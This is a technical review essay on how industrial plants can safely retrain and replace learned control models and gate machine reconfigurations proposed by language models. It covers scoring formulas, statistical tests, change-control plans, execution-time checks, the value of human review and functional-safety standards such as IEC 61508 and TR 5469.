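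The ratio can be the same for a very steady line and a bad one. η is 0.05 if the middle half of the readings lies between 9.995 and 10.005 mm, but also if it lies between 10.09 and 10.15 mm, mostly out of tolerance. Good control also lowers the ratio. For a centred, normally distributed output, it is about 0.07 at a Cpk of 3.05 and 0.06 at 3.81, so a policy that runs the line well may make it harder to qualify data for its successor. Because η covers only outputs, it doesn't show whether the setpoints varied enough for a process model to learn their effects.

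### What the scores reward

The process models compete on a score for which lower is better:

S = 0.5·(1 − ρ) + 0.3·RMdSE + 0.2·(1 − MDA)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, RMdSE is the root median squared error, and MDA is the share of predictions that get the direction of change right. The reported averages are 0.72, 0.05 and 0.78, which give

0.5 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.140 + 0.015 + 0.044 = 0.199

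This matches the reported score of 0.20, but the score penalises errors that matter for control only lightly. Rank and direction don't measure the size of a change, so a model that predicts only half of every change gets a perfect score on both. If the error is in the normalised units the software uses for training, a model could be off by half a signal's range and still score 0.15, better than the reported average. Gu and colleagues chose a median because sensor data contain outliers, but a median also hides large errors that occur less than half the time, such as those on an occasional unfamiliar batch.

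For the policies, higher is better:

S = 0.3·R + 0.2·Cpk − 0.5·|Δ|

R is the cumulative reward, Cpk the capability index, and Δ the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and those observed on the line. Gu and colleagues call the last part the operator-trust term. They include it because even a superior policy fails if operators don't trust it and keep overriding it. When they disabled the term for six months at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies, although all had met the accuracy and Cpk thresholds. Another argument for the term is that the process model has the most data near past setpoints, so a policy that stays close to them is less likely to exploit the model's errors.

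Still, the term measures similarity to past practice, which is not the same as trust. It would have penalised the unusual valve moves that the model at ENEOS Materials made. Also, once a policy runs the line, the observed setpoints are presumably its own, so "past practice" gradually comes to mean the setpoints chosen by earlier models.

As printed, the formula also averages signed differences before taking the absolute value. A policy that spends half its time 10 °C above the usual setpoint and half 10 °C below therefore gets no penalty, while one that is always 1 °C above is penalised. Averaging absolute differences would fix this, and the software may already do so. The penalty is also one term in a sum, so other gains can offset it, although Gu and colleagues call it a gate. Raising Cpk from 3.05 to 3.81 adds 0.15 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for a deviation of 0.30.

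The 23% is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues report 15 policies, but three of 15 is 20% and four of 15 is 27%. Three of 13 would be 23%, so perhaps two of the policies never ran. Even if the count was three of 15, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 48%. They also report no override rate with the term switched on, so there is nothing to compare the 23% with.

### How strong is the production evidence?

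Gu and colleagues report an average Cpk of 2.63 for uncontrolled operation, 3.05 for tuned PID control and 3.37 to 3.81 for the learned policies. The headline improvement of 28 to 45% is relative to uncontrolled operation, which they simulated by feeding the observed setpoints into the learned process model.

The policies' results may be simulated too. The comparison covers "identical production runs", and two controllers can't both drive the same physical run, so at least one set of results must be calculated. Most likely it is the policies' results, calculated with the same process model that trained them. If so, part of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors. The paper's conclusion nevertheless attributes the improvement to production deployments.

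The index is also oddly high. At a Cpk of 2.63, the nearer limit is 7.9 standard deviations from the mean, so bad product should be very rare even without control. Yet the same table lists constraint violations of 7% for uncontrolled operation and none for either controller. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1.6% of values can lie that far from the mean, whatever the distribution. Either the average includes some outputs with a much lower index, or the two rows measure different things. A buyer should ask for the Cpk of the worst output.

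Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents but don't give the number of operating hours. Ten lines running nonstop since January 2023 would have run for about 320,000 hours without an incident, barely enough to rule out a rate of one incident per 100,000 hours. They acknowledge that their figures come from internal dashboards that nobody outside has audited. I think the paper is fairly good evidence that a company can replace models automatically for years with PID control as a fallback, but much weaker evidence that the new models were better than the ones they replaced.

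### Testing an update while the machine runs

Gu and colleagues require a candidate model to outperform the one in service, but they describe no test of whether its lead could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues add such a test. Their system keeps two copies of a neural network, a live copy that a predictive controller uses and an idle copy for retraining.

The system detects drift from the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on the latest measurement. While the model fits, raising a parameter would reduce the error on some measurements and increase it on others, so the gradients vary around a steady average. Suppose a model predicts that the melt warms by 2 °C per unit of heater power, but the true figure has risen to 2.2 °C. With power x, the gradient of half the squared error is −(2.2x − 2x)·x = −0.2x², which is negative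 every time, apart from noise. The system smooths the gradients and raises an alarm when the Mahalanobis distance between the smoothed gradients and the normal average exceeds a threshold.

It then retrains the idle copy on a few hundred new measurements. Adjusting every weight with so little data invites overfitting, so the system leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

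For a 100 × 100 matrix, B can be a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts 200 numbers instead of 10,000. Because B starts at zero, the new model begins as an exact copy of the old one.

Next, both copies predict the same fresh measurements, and the system subtracts the live copy's loss from the idle copy's at each step. Pairing the losses this way prevents an easy or difficult stretch from favouring either copy. The system then uses a moving-block bootstrap to test whether the average difference could be due to chance. It joins random blocks of three consecutive differences into a series as long as the original, takes the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. The idle copy goes live only if the improvement is significant at the 5% level. After three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and call a person.

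Resampling blocks instead of single values allows for the similarity of neighbouring errors, but blocks of three steps seem too short. In the manufacturing example, each loss covers a forecast of 50 steps, so consecutive losses overlap almost entirely and the test probably underestimates the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the block length.

The example simulates a metal 3D printer that melts steel with a laser. The controller has to keep the melted pool within a range of depths while the steel's properties gradually change. Without updates, the pool exceeded its upper depth limit in 46% of time steps. This fell to 18% with an update at every step and 15.5% with tested updates. Updating clearly helped, but the difference between 18% and 15.5% is less convincing because each figure appears to come from a single simulated print. The controller was also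 supposed to respect each limit with 95% probability, but even with tested updates it stayed within the upper limit in only 84.5% of time steps.

The outdated model stays in control while its replacement is prepared and tested. On the printer, a new model can take over about 400 steps after an alarm: 50 to clear old forecasts, 300 to collect training data and 50 for the test. This takes 14 seconds at 35.5 milliseconds a step, but would take nearly seven hours on an extruder with one reading a minute. In 30 repetitions of a simpler simulated task, two of the methods that updated at every step generally tracked the target better and broke fewer limits than the slower, tested updates. But on the printer, updating at every step made the control unstable. The test made little difference to average accuracy, but it prevented some very poor runs when the system retrained the whole network.

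After a replacement, the system needs another 700 steps to recalibrate its drift detector, so the new model runs without a working detector when least is known about it. A simple limit on prediction error could cover this period. Chen and colleagues also point out that their test measures prediction, not control, because measuring control would require letting the model control the plant first.

### Why a worse model eventually passes

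Any test with a 5% error rate sometimes passes an update that improves nothing. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Testing many candidates on one test set raises the risk that a worse model passes. Suppose every candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the comparison, and a candidate passes if it scores higher. Each has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 13 candidates passes is 89%, and 13 candidates is about a year's worth at Gu and colleagues' rate. Comparing several variants in each cycle raises the chance further. After a false pass, the plant has a worse model although its records show an improvement. The lucky score also becomes the score to beat, so a later candidate that is better may fail.

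In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied an automatic search for better classifiers of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the search kept whichever candidate gained most on a fixed test set. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. A test set five times as large only reduced this to 71. This simple rule still ended with as much real improvement as any other rule tested, because the good changes outweighed the bad ones. That result is less reassuring for a plant, because every accepted version is used in production.

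The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose tells the search only which candidate won, if any, and withholds the scores. It also requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. With K candidates per round, an overall error budget α and p earlier promotions, each comparison in round t may use only

δ = α / [t(t + 1)·(p + 1)(p + 2)·C(t − 1, p)·K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions in the earlier rounds. With four candidates and a budget of 5%, δ is 0.003 in the first round and about 2 in 10 billion in round 13 after three promotions. This looks prohibitive, but the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect grows only by a factor of about 1.9. The method accepted no false improvements in the experiment and matched the simple rule's final result.

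*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) instead accounts for the similarity between successive model versions, because the standard correction for reusing test data is too strict when most changes are beneficial or closely related. A plant with enough production can avoid reusing test data. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) recommends using each test set only once or hiding it completely from the developer. It also describes a pass condition with a margin, such as requiring the new model to lead by at least two percentage points, with the lead estimated to within one point.

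Fresh data don't prevent gradual decline if the approval rules allow slightly worse models. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In one of their simulations, a new version could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on another. Each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measures swapped at each update. After eight updates, both measures had fallen by five points. Comparing each version only with its predecessor didn't prevent this decline, but comparing it with every approved version controlled it. Comparing only with the original isn't enough either, because later gains can then be lost.

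Gu and colleagues' gate allows no such margin on the aggregate, but one output could still get worse from version to version while the others compensate. Their absolute thresholds limit how much worse it can get. Drift makes long-term comparison harder. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for repeated tests control errors only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution. For process models, a plant can rerun the old versions on current data, so the comparison is fair even after drift.

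### Change plans approved in advance

A person can approve the rules for a series of updates instead of approving each update. The best-developed example comes from medical devices. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US medical regulator, the FDA, asks for a plan containing a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need one.

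US rules for plants with hazardous chemicals require a plant to consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, and who has to authorise it, but they exempt "replacements in kind" (J. J. Keller, 2024). OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, defines a replacement in kind as one that satisfies the design specification. This is usually clear for a pump, but for a model it depends on how much the specification covers. If the specification lists only inputs and outputs, almost any model would qualify, including a dangerous one.

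Medicine manufacturing may stay stricter. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* excludes from critical applications any model that keeps learning during use. It also requires manufacturers to evaluate whether to retest a fixed model whenever they change it, and to record how often they have used each set of test data. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the draft's exclusions and has scheduled a workshop on the annex for mid-2026.

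For the pipe line, a change plan could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed without approval | New weights for the process model and policy, trained on qualified data from permitted grades |
| Always needs approval | New sensors, grades, reward weights or architectures; wider setpoint limits; any change to the runtime guard or to this plan |
| Test data | Production runs that no earlier candidate has used |
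| Pass conditions | Every minimum in the quality model, no output worse than under any approved version that still fits the equipment, and a pass on every recorded fault |
| Introduction | Setpoints within 2 °C of the usual recipe for one shift, then within 5 °C for a week |
| Rollback | Automatic, if scrap or prediction error exceeds its limit |
| Human review | After two failed candidates in a row, any rollback, a change of equipment, or ten updates since the last review |

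Replaying recorded faults helps protect against updates that are better on average but worse in an emergency. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends doing this at every update. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose adding each confirmed failure to the tests for later versions. They report no experiments, but this part of their proposal is sensible and takes little effort. Machine experts should help set the pass conditions. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) requires agreement with machine experts and the operations department before any automation goes into service.

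A change of equipment deserves human review because it can make the old tests irrelevant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when the machine changes. Equipment and process changes trigger most retraining in Gu and colleagues' system, so a person could have to review most retraining cycles under this rule. That adds less work than it might seem, because whoever plans and signs off a new screw or die can approve the retraining at the same time.

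### Returning to the old model

*AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) lists a controlled rollout and a rollback procedure among its requirements for updating models in operation. To be able to roll back, the plant has to keep the old weights with the matching data preparation, scaling constants and setpoint limits, because a model built for normalised temperatures will give wrong outputs on raw ones. If the software uses the process model's residuals to monitor the policy, the plant should roll back both together. In Chen and colleagues' design, removing the correction BA restores the original network exactly.

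However, the old model may no longer fit the machine. If the plant retrained because it had replaced a worn screw, the new screw would pump too much melt at the speeds the previous policy sets. Gu and colleagues' system switches to PID control when retraining fails, which is safer after such a change. If the system retrained only because new data had arrived, the previous version probably still fits, and switching to PID control would needlessly reduce performance.

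A plant can estimate how much extra scrap a bad update will produce before it is rolled back. Suppose a new version doubles scrap from 2 to 4%, and each pipe is an independent trial. Detecting this with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 390 pipes, of which about eight are extra scrap. At 60 pipes an hour, the rollback comes after six and a half hours. Many plants would accept that much scrap in exchange for updates without approval. The calculation doesn't apply to a version that might burst the barrel, because even one such failure is too many, and the plant must still rely on the pressure shutdown to prevent it.

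## When may a model reconfigure a machine or production line by itself?

Under the change plan for the pipe line, software can install retrained models without approval, but a person must approve new grades, wider setpoint limits and changes to the runtime guard. Those changes alter the conditions under which engineers tested the model and judged the machine safe. A language model can now draft such a change in seconds, but checking it takes longer.

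### Kinds of reconfiguration and levels of autonomy

| Kind of change | Example on the pipe line | What else it can upset |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | New PID gains, or a higher limit on screw speed | Stability of the loop, margin to the pressure shutdown |
| Software | A rewritten PLC program | Alarms and interlocks in the same program |
| Equipment and routing | A new die, or an order moved to another extruder | Guards, sensor positions, where people stand |
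| Task | Recycled polymer instead of new | The digital twin, quality limits, how often people have to step in |

One change often brings others with it. A larger die may need a slower screw, a new recipe and a different cooling tank.

Scales of industrial autonomy grade a separate matter, which is who decides on a change. The German initiative Plattform Industrie 4.0 published one in 2019, with levels from 0, where people have full control, to 5. At level 3, people confirm the solutions that the system recommends. At level 4, the system runs by itself within fixed boundaries while people supervise. Only level 5 covers operation with changing boundaries and nobody present. A plant can be at level 4 for routine control and level 3 for reconfiguration, so a single level for the whole plant would not show the difference.

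*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) makes a simpler distinction between an automaton, which follows predefined rules in a predictable environment, and an autonomous system, which interprets its situation and adapts its behaviour to reach an objective. Xia's prototypes are autonomous in this sense, but they still need human intervention in safety-critical conditions, which Xia lists as a limitation.

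### Why a new arrangement needs a new hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a machine could injure someone and the protection against each, but it applies to only one arrangement of the machine. Koo, Rothbauer and colleagues (2021) point out in *SQUADfps* that a factory must repeat its risk assessment after every reconfiguration before it may operate again, and that doing this by hand is too slow if the line changes for every order.

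A method from Bosch and Siemens automates part of the safety assessment. A database holds the tasks people do at each machine, the hazards of those tasks and the available safety functions. For each hazard, the software combines the severity of the injury, how often people do the task and how easily they could avoid harm into a required performance level from a to e. The machine-safety standard ISO 13849 uses these levels to grade the reliability of a safety function. The software then checks whether the installed protection reaches the required level.

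In the paper's example, a robot arm assembles small rolls while a worker frequently loads parts nearby. A shearing injury would be severe and, because the arm moves fast, hard to avoid. The required performance level is therefore e, but the light curtain provides only level d. The software also detects that nothing protects a technician who adjusts the arm's tool. A different arm, with a sensor skin that switches it off when someone comes too close, covers both hazards. A safety engineer still gives the final approval.

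The example also shows why the kind of change is a poor guide to the danger. If the first arm moved slowly enough for the worker to get out of the way, the standard would require only level d, and the light curtain would be enough. Raising one speed parameter can therefore invalidate the hazard analysis, while replacing the whole arm may reduce the danger.

Koo and colleagues assess product quality separately from injury. They score a fault's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the three scores. Crushing the plastic roll scores 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 with the first arm and a human inspector, and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 with the second arm and a laser scanner. They are right to separate the two assessments, because a gentler gripper does not protect the worker's hand.

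The method can find only hazards that someone has entered. If two machines are harmless alone but leave a gap between them that can trap an arm, the method finds the hazard only if the database contains a rule about such gaps. The case study is a worked example, so it does not show how often the method misses hazards.

### A gate, step by step

Suppose a model proposes to move an urgent order for 32 mm pipe from line 1 to line 2, which is idle. A gate for this change could have eight steps:

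1. **Proposal.** The model submits the order, the new settings, the conditions it relies on (line 2 is idle and has the right die) and an expiry time.
2. **Authority check.** Software establishes which program sent the proposal and whether that program may change line 2.
3. **Constraint and hazard check.** Every setting must be within its range, and every hazard of the new arrangement must have adequate protection.
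4. **Simulation.** A digital twin runs the changeover and the first hours of production.
5. **Approval.** A person, or a rule that a person approved earlier, accepts the change.
6. **Recheck at the moment of effect.** Line 2's controller confirms that the conditions still hold.
7. **Limited activation.** The line runs slowly for an hour while staff measure every pipe.
8. **Observation and rollback.** If scrap or pressure exceeds its limit, the line stops or returns to its previous settings.

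NAMUR's recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request, covers much of this sequence. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* page dates it to 10 March 2025. According to Valve World Expo, it describes a highly automated way for software outside the core control system to send it recommendations without endangering the plant's safety or availability. It also hides the plant's internal design from whoever sends the request.

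Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) built all six steps of the system in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* on one industrial computer. The computer authenticates the sender and checks its permissions, then checks that the request is complete. Next, it maps a general term such as "motor speed" to the actual values in the controller. The request waits in a priority queue until the plant is ready to accept it, which may require certain staff to be present. Finally, the computer calculates the new values and checks them against their limits.

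*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) illustrates the last check with a water tank. Outside software may request closing the inlet valve, but the system accepts the request only if the water is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. If a request changes several values, the system must make all the changes or none. Otherwise, an extruder's screw might speed up without the increase in barrel temperature that the higher speed requires.

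Zhao and colleagues tested one valid case and seven invalid ones, which operators triggered by hand in a laboratory. The system set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute as requested and handled the seven invalid cases correctly. In one invalid case, the operator had permission to change flow rates but not motor speeds. Another was invalid because a key person was absent. Trying each fault once shows that the checks exist but can't give a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues say industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice.

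Two details of their design need attention if the sender is a learned model. An optimiser installed on the gateway counts as trusted and skips the first step, so an error in its permissions would go unnoticed. The readiness check uses data that another program collects from the plant at intervals, so the data may be out of date. The six steps don't include a hazard analysis or a simulation, so a plant has to add those itself.

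### Language models that propose changes

*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) tests a system of this kind on four virtual lines where robots sort surgical instruments. A language model turns an operator's request into a structured requirement. The system generates three candidate strategies, runs them in a digital twin and discards any that break a limit, such as minimum throughput. The operator then decides whether to adopt the best remaining strategy.

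Of 28 workflow tests, 18 ended as specified, including those where the system correctly refused a request. For example, all three candidates fell short of a request for 120 instruments an hour on every line, and the system recommended none. Only three of ten requests for a new strategy were completed without manual correction, and with so few requests the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 65%. The system caught seven of eight invalid inputs. The eighth set a throughput target for line −2, and the system continued processing it until the test script cancelled it.

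In another test, the operator asked line 1 to handle everything except scissors first. The system translated this as "first come, first served". The digital twin then simulated the wrong rule and reported no deviation from it. The strategy failed only because its throughput was too low. With higher throughput, it might have been recommended to the operator. All 12 outputs Ko and Lin checked for format were valid, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. A digital twin can show what a proposal would do, but a person or another system has to compare the proposal with the original request.

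Ko and Lin's scoring script passed 18 cases, but the researchers read the records and found that four of these should have failed. The script also failed three correct responses. A plant that lets a script approve reconfigurations should first test the script against human judgement.

*A Model-Based Approach to Automated Digital Twin Generation in Manufacturing* (Alexopoulos, Bompotas et al., 2024) connects a similar loop to hardware. A language model writes a production process, and an engineer watches it run in a 3D simulation and sends back corrections. Once the engineer approves the process, it can run on a demonstration line of miniature machines, including a robot arm, a warehouse and a punching machine. Rosenthal's gate for the simulated distillation column works without an engineer's review, but the language model only chooses purity targets within a fixed arrangement.

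### Right when decided, wrong when executed

Ko and Lin's system took about ten minutes on average from a request to the final record, and a plant can change a good deal in that time. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) study what happens to a command when the plant changes in the meantime.

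Their example is an assembly station where a planner based on a language model decides to restart a stopped conveyor and pick up the next part. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. When the command arrives, it is still well formed, and it was correct when the planner issued it, but it would now start a conveyor that someone has deliberately paused.

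The remedy begins with attaching conditions to the command. The restart command is valid only for a limited time, and only if the line is in its running state and the gripper is open. Software called XAIR checks these conditions again before releasing the command, but it can check only the conditions it receives. When the planner left out the condition about the line, XAIR released the command after every pause. The problem disappeared when the operator's rules added that condition to every restart. The plant should therefore decide which conditions are mandatory instead of leaving this to the model.

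XAIR reads a copy of the line's state because the controller holds the state itself. If, for example, the copy is 5 milliseconds behind and the command takes effect 8 milliseconds after the check, the check will miss any pause within those 13 milliseconds. A faster check would shorten the interval but could not remove it.

D'Agati and colleagues measured this on several set-ups, among them a single server, containers with an artificial network delay, a local Wi-Fi network, a wide-area link and two small embedded boards. Most of the set-ups included an emulated controller that ran its program every 10 milliseconds. The researchers scheduled the pauses themselves, so they knew in advance which commands should fail. In the container set-up, with XAIR rechecking each command before release, the results were:

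| Check in the controller | Restarted a paused line | Restarted after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Is the line running now? | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Is the state's version unchanged? | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The first figure depends on when the pauses came, so the length of the interval is more informative. With containers, the check on the copy missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was submitted. The corresponding range was 20 to 40 milliseconds on the Wi-Fi network and 160 to 200 milliseconds on the wide-area link, where 200 was the longest delay tested.

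The version in the last row is a counter that the controller raises whenever the line's state changes. If the planner read "running, version 41", its command means "restart if the version is still 41". A pause raises the counter to 42, so the controller rejects the command. The controller compares the versions and starts the conveyor in the same pass through its program, so the state cannot change between the two steps. If the operator has ended the pause, the line is running again but the counter is at 43, and the controller still rejects the command. A check of only the present state would accept it, even though the operator may have removed the part that the robot was about to pick up.

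D'Agati and colleagues note that the zeros follow from the design. They measured the interval that a check on a copy leaves open, and how often the simpler check misses a pause that has ended. They repeated the main test on OpenPLC, a software PLC, where about one in six unchecked commands acted on a paused line, compared with none of 180 for either check in the controller.

The counter must cover only what the command depends on. If it also increases with every sensor reading, the controller will reject valid commands. If irrelevant updates arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance of a needless rejection during a delay Δ is 1 − e^(−λΔ), which is 39% for 100 updates a second and a delay of 5 milliseconds. In one test, the controller had three other values that each changed 100 times a second. It rejected every valid command when one counter covered everything, but none of 800 valid commands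 when the counter covered only the line's state.

The prototypes used software controllers, and the effect on OpenPLC was a number written to memory, with no motor attached. That program's counter also reset to zero on restart and wrapped around after about 327 seconds, so a very old command could match by accident. The method works only for state that the executing controller owns. If the product variant is stored in the factory's order system, the controller has only a copy of it, and the interval remains.

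A failed check should never hold back a stop command, so XAIR releases stop commands without these checks. It also cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without this cancellation, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop, and with it none did. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and remain separate safety functions.

### Approvals that expire

When a reconfiguration waits for a person's approval, delays of minutes matter more than delays of milliseconds. D'Agati and colleagues examined a production log from a job shop, a factory that routes small orders between machines. Within a minute, the machine's situation had changed for fewer than 1% of decisions, but for 14% of those made at the moment the machine became free. Within an hour, it had changed for between 5 and 43%, depending on how the plant schedules its work. This is only one log, but it suggests that an approval about an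 hour old needs to be checked again before it is used.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate an expiry time for each approval:

time to expiry = distance to the limit / recent average change per step

If the melt pressure is 12 bar below its limit and has lately been changing by 2 bar a minute, the approval lasts six minutes. A steadier pressure would make it last longer. In five simulated software and IT systems, between 3.4 and 24.7% of correct approvals were no longer valid eight time steps later. The expiry rule reduced this to between 0 and 1.8%. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues compared the effects on reward, a fixed deadline lowered the average from −960 with no check to −1,200, while the expiry rule left it at −960.

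The approvals in this comparison came from a fixed rule that served as the reference for correctness. Shraga and colleagues also replayed approvals from four language models in one of the systems, and between 11.5% and 36.8% were invalid by the time they were used. Those figures include both expired approvals and approvals that were wrong from the start. The expiry rule also assumes that the near future resembles the recent past, so it would not react in time if a filter suddenly clogged. The rule helps decide when to ask for a new approval, but the controller still has to make the last check.

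### Trying the change and undoing it

Some machines accept changes only in certain states. In the modular plants that Zhao and colleagues describe, a module must enter a state such as idle before its parameters can change. Limited activation follows the change and should start by confirming that the change took effect. XAIR lists the effect of a released command as unknown until the controller or actuator reports back.

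A lost reply can cause the software to apply the same change twice. Suppose a model sends a command to raise screw speed by 30%, receives no reply and sends the command again. If the software applies both, the speed rises by 69%. XAIR avoids this by giving each command an identifier and releasing it only once. Sending an absolute speed instead of a percentage increase also works.

Undoing a reconfiguration is harder than reinstalling an old model. If the urgent pipe order fails on line 2, line 1 may already have a different die or be running another order. Going back is then a new reconfiguration with its own hazards, and should pass through the gate again. The plant should decide on a safe stopping state before the reconfiguration starts, since stopping may be the only change that is always available. Even stopping takes planning on an extruder, because plastic left in a hot barrel degrades.

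### How likely may an error be?

When only money is at stake, the plant can calculate the answer. Suppose a reconfiguration gains €500 if it is right and loses €50,000 if it is wrong, and p is the chance that it is wrong. Acting pays on average if

500·(1 − p) > 50,000·p, so p < 500/50,500 ≈ 1%

The plant needs about 300 similar changes without an error to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Ko and Lin's system falls far short of that, since 10 of its 28 tests did not end as specified. But if limited activation reveals the mistake early enough to cut the loss to €5,000, acting pays up to an error rate of about 9%.

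As with drift alarms, such a calculation is unsuitable for injuries. If the gain rose to €50,000, the formula would allow a 50% chance of error, and nobody should expose a worker to that risk because an order is lucrative. The worker who bears the risk also doesn't receive the gain, and nobody can measure p for an arrangement that has never run. A plant therefore needs fixed limits that apply however large the saving. The model may not change a safety function, and the reconfiguration may not go ahead if any hazard lacks adequate protection.

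### What human approval adds

A person may know things that no database contains, such as that a contractor is working behind line 2 this week. A person can also notice that "first come, first served" is not what the operator asked for. But human review causes delay, during which the approved conditions may change, and reviewers become less attentive when nearly every proposal is fine.

The financial example shows how much the value of review depends on that attention. Suppose a review costs €100 and catches 80% of the wrong proposals without rejecting any right ones. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, the average result per proposal is 400 − 10,500p euros with review and 500 − 50,500p without it. Below an error rate of 0.25%, the model should act alone because the review costs more than it saves. Between 0.25% and 3.8%, review is worthwhile, and above 3.8% the plant should reject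 the proposals.

If reviewers approve changes out of habit and catch only 10% of errors, the result with review becomes 400 − 45,500p. This is better than no review only when p exceeds 2%, where both options lose money. In this example, an inattentive reviewer therefore adds no value at any error rate, though their signature may still reassure people.

A plant can measure how attentive its reviewers are by occasionally inserting a faulty proposal that the software will not execute, and counting how many they catch. Ko and Lin's trial doesn't show how many faults reviewers would catch, because only four results reached the final human review and all four passed, leaving nothing to reject. The reviewers were also the researchers who had built the system, and were probably more attentive than an operator on a night shift.

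People have less to review if they approve arrangements in advance instead of one change at a time. If the pipe plant has five grades, four dies and three routes, there are 60 combinations. A safety engineer has to analyse just six cases if the hazards depend only on the route and on whether the line runs fast or slow. The model may then switch between the combinations by itself, provided each has passed its quality trials and the controller rechecks the conditions at the moment of the change. The safety engineer must analyse any new case, such as a new route past a walkway, before the model may use it.

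## What do safety standards and law require?

A plant that lets a model switch between approved arrangements also has to follow standards and laws on machine safety. Most of them base their requirements on what the model does. A model that sets barrel temperatures faces few special requirements, but the same kind of model in an emergency stop faces many.

### How the standards treat software

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SIL bands, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Relays and sensors fail at random as they age, so engineers can add up their failure rates and compare the total with the band. A software fault is systematic, because the same inputs trigger it every time until someone corrects it. For software, the standard therefore relies mainly on how developers specify, write and test the program. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification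 of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) summarises the process, in which engineers identify dangerous situations, assess the risk of each and use stricter methods where the risk is high, and an independent body then checks their work.

An assessor expects to trace every safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that confirm it. The standard also rates development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). From SIL 2 upwards, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running.

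Two related standards cover machines: ISO 13849, which uses the performance levels described earlier, and IEC 62061, which uses SIL 1 to 3. Level d corresponds to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3. Both standards allow a simpler process if engineers build the program from ready-made blocks on a certified safety PLC, and both refer to IEC 61508 for the most demanding software. Engineers can't use the simpler process for a learned model, because its behaviour comes from fitted weights rather than ready-made blocks.

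A pressure shutdown may have the rule "at 350 bar, cut power to the motor". A programmer can write this in one line, and a tester can check it just below and just above 350 bar. If a network instead learns to recognise dangerous pressure patterns, no line of code contains the rule. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists several such problems, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift. But it also states that a model can meet functional safety requirements if the model rests on a well-understood scientific relationship. A straight line fitted to a sensor's calibration data is also a learned model, and an assessor can check it easily.

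Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in early 2024 and concluded that methods for explaining a network's outputs can reveal its errors and biases during development. They expect these methods to contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information about the system. These conclusions rest on informed opinion, and the experts came from the researchers' own contacts in German-speaking countries. When a network is small enough for its limits to be proved, such a proof is closer to what an assessor needs.

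### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels, from A1 to D, by their connection to a safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies these levels. The examples below are for the pipe line.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | A camera model that stops the saw when it detects a hand |
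| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for early signs of a failing shutdown sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions | A language model that writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A model that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that often drives the pressure to the shutdown limit |
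| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A forecast on the operator's screen |

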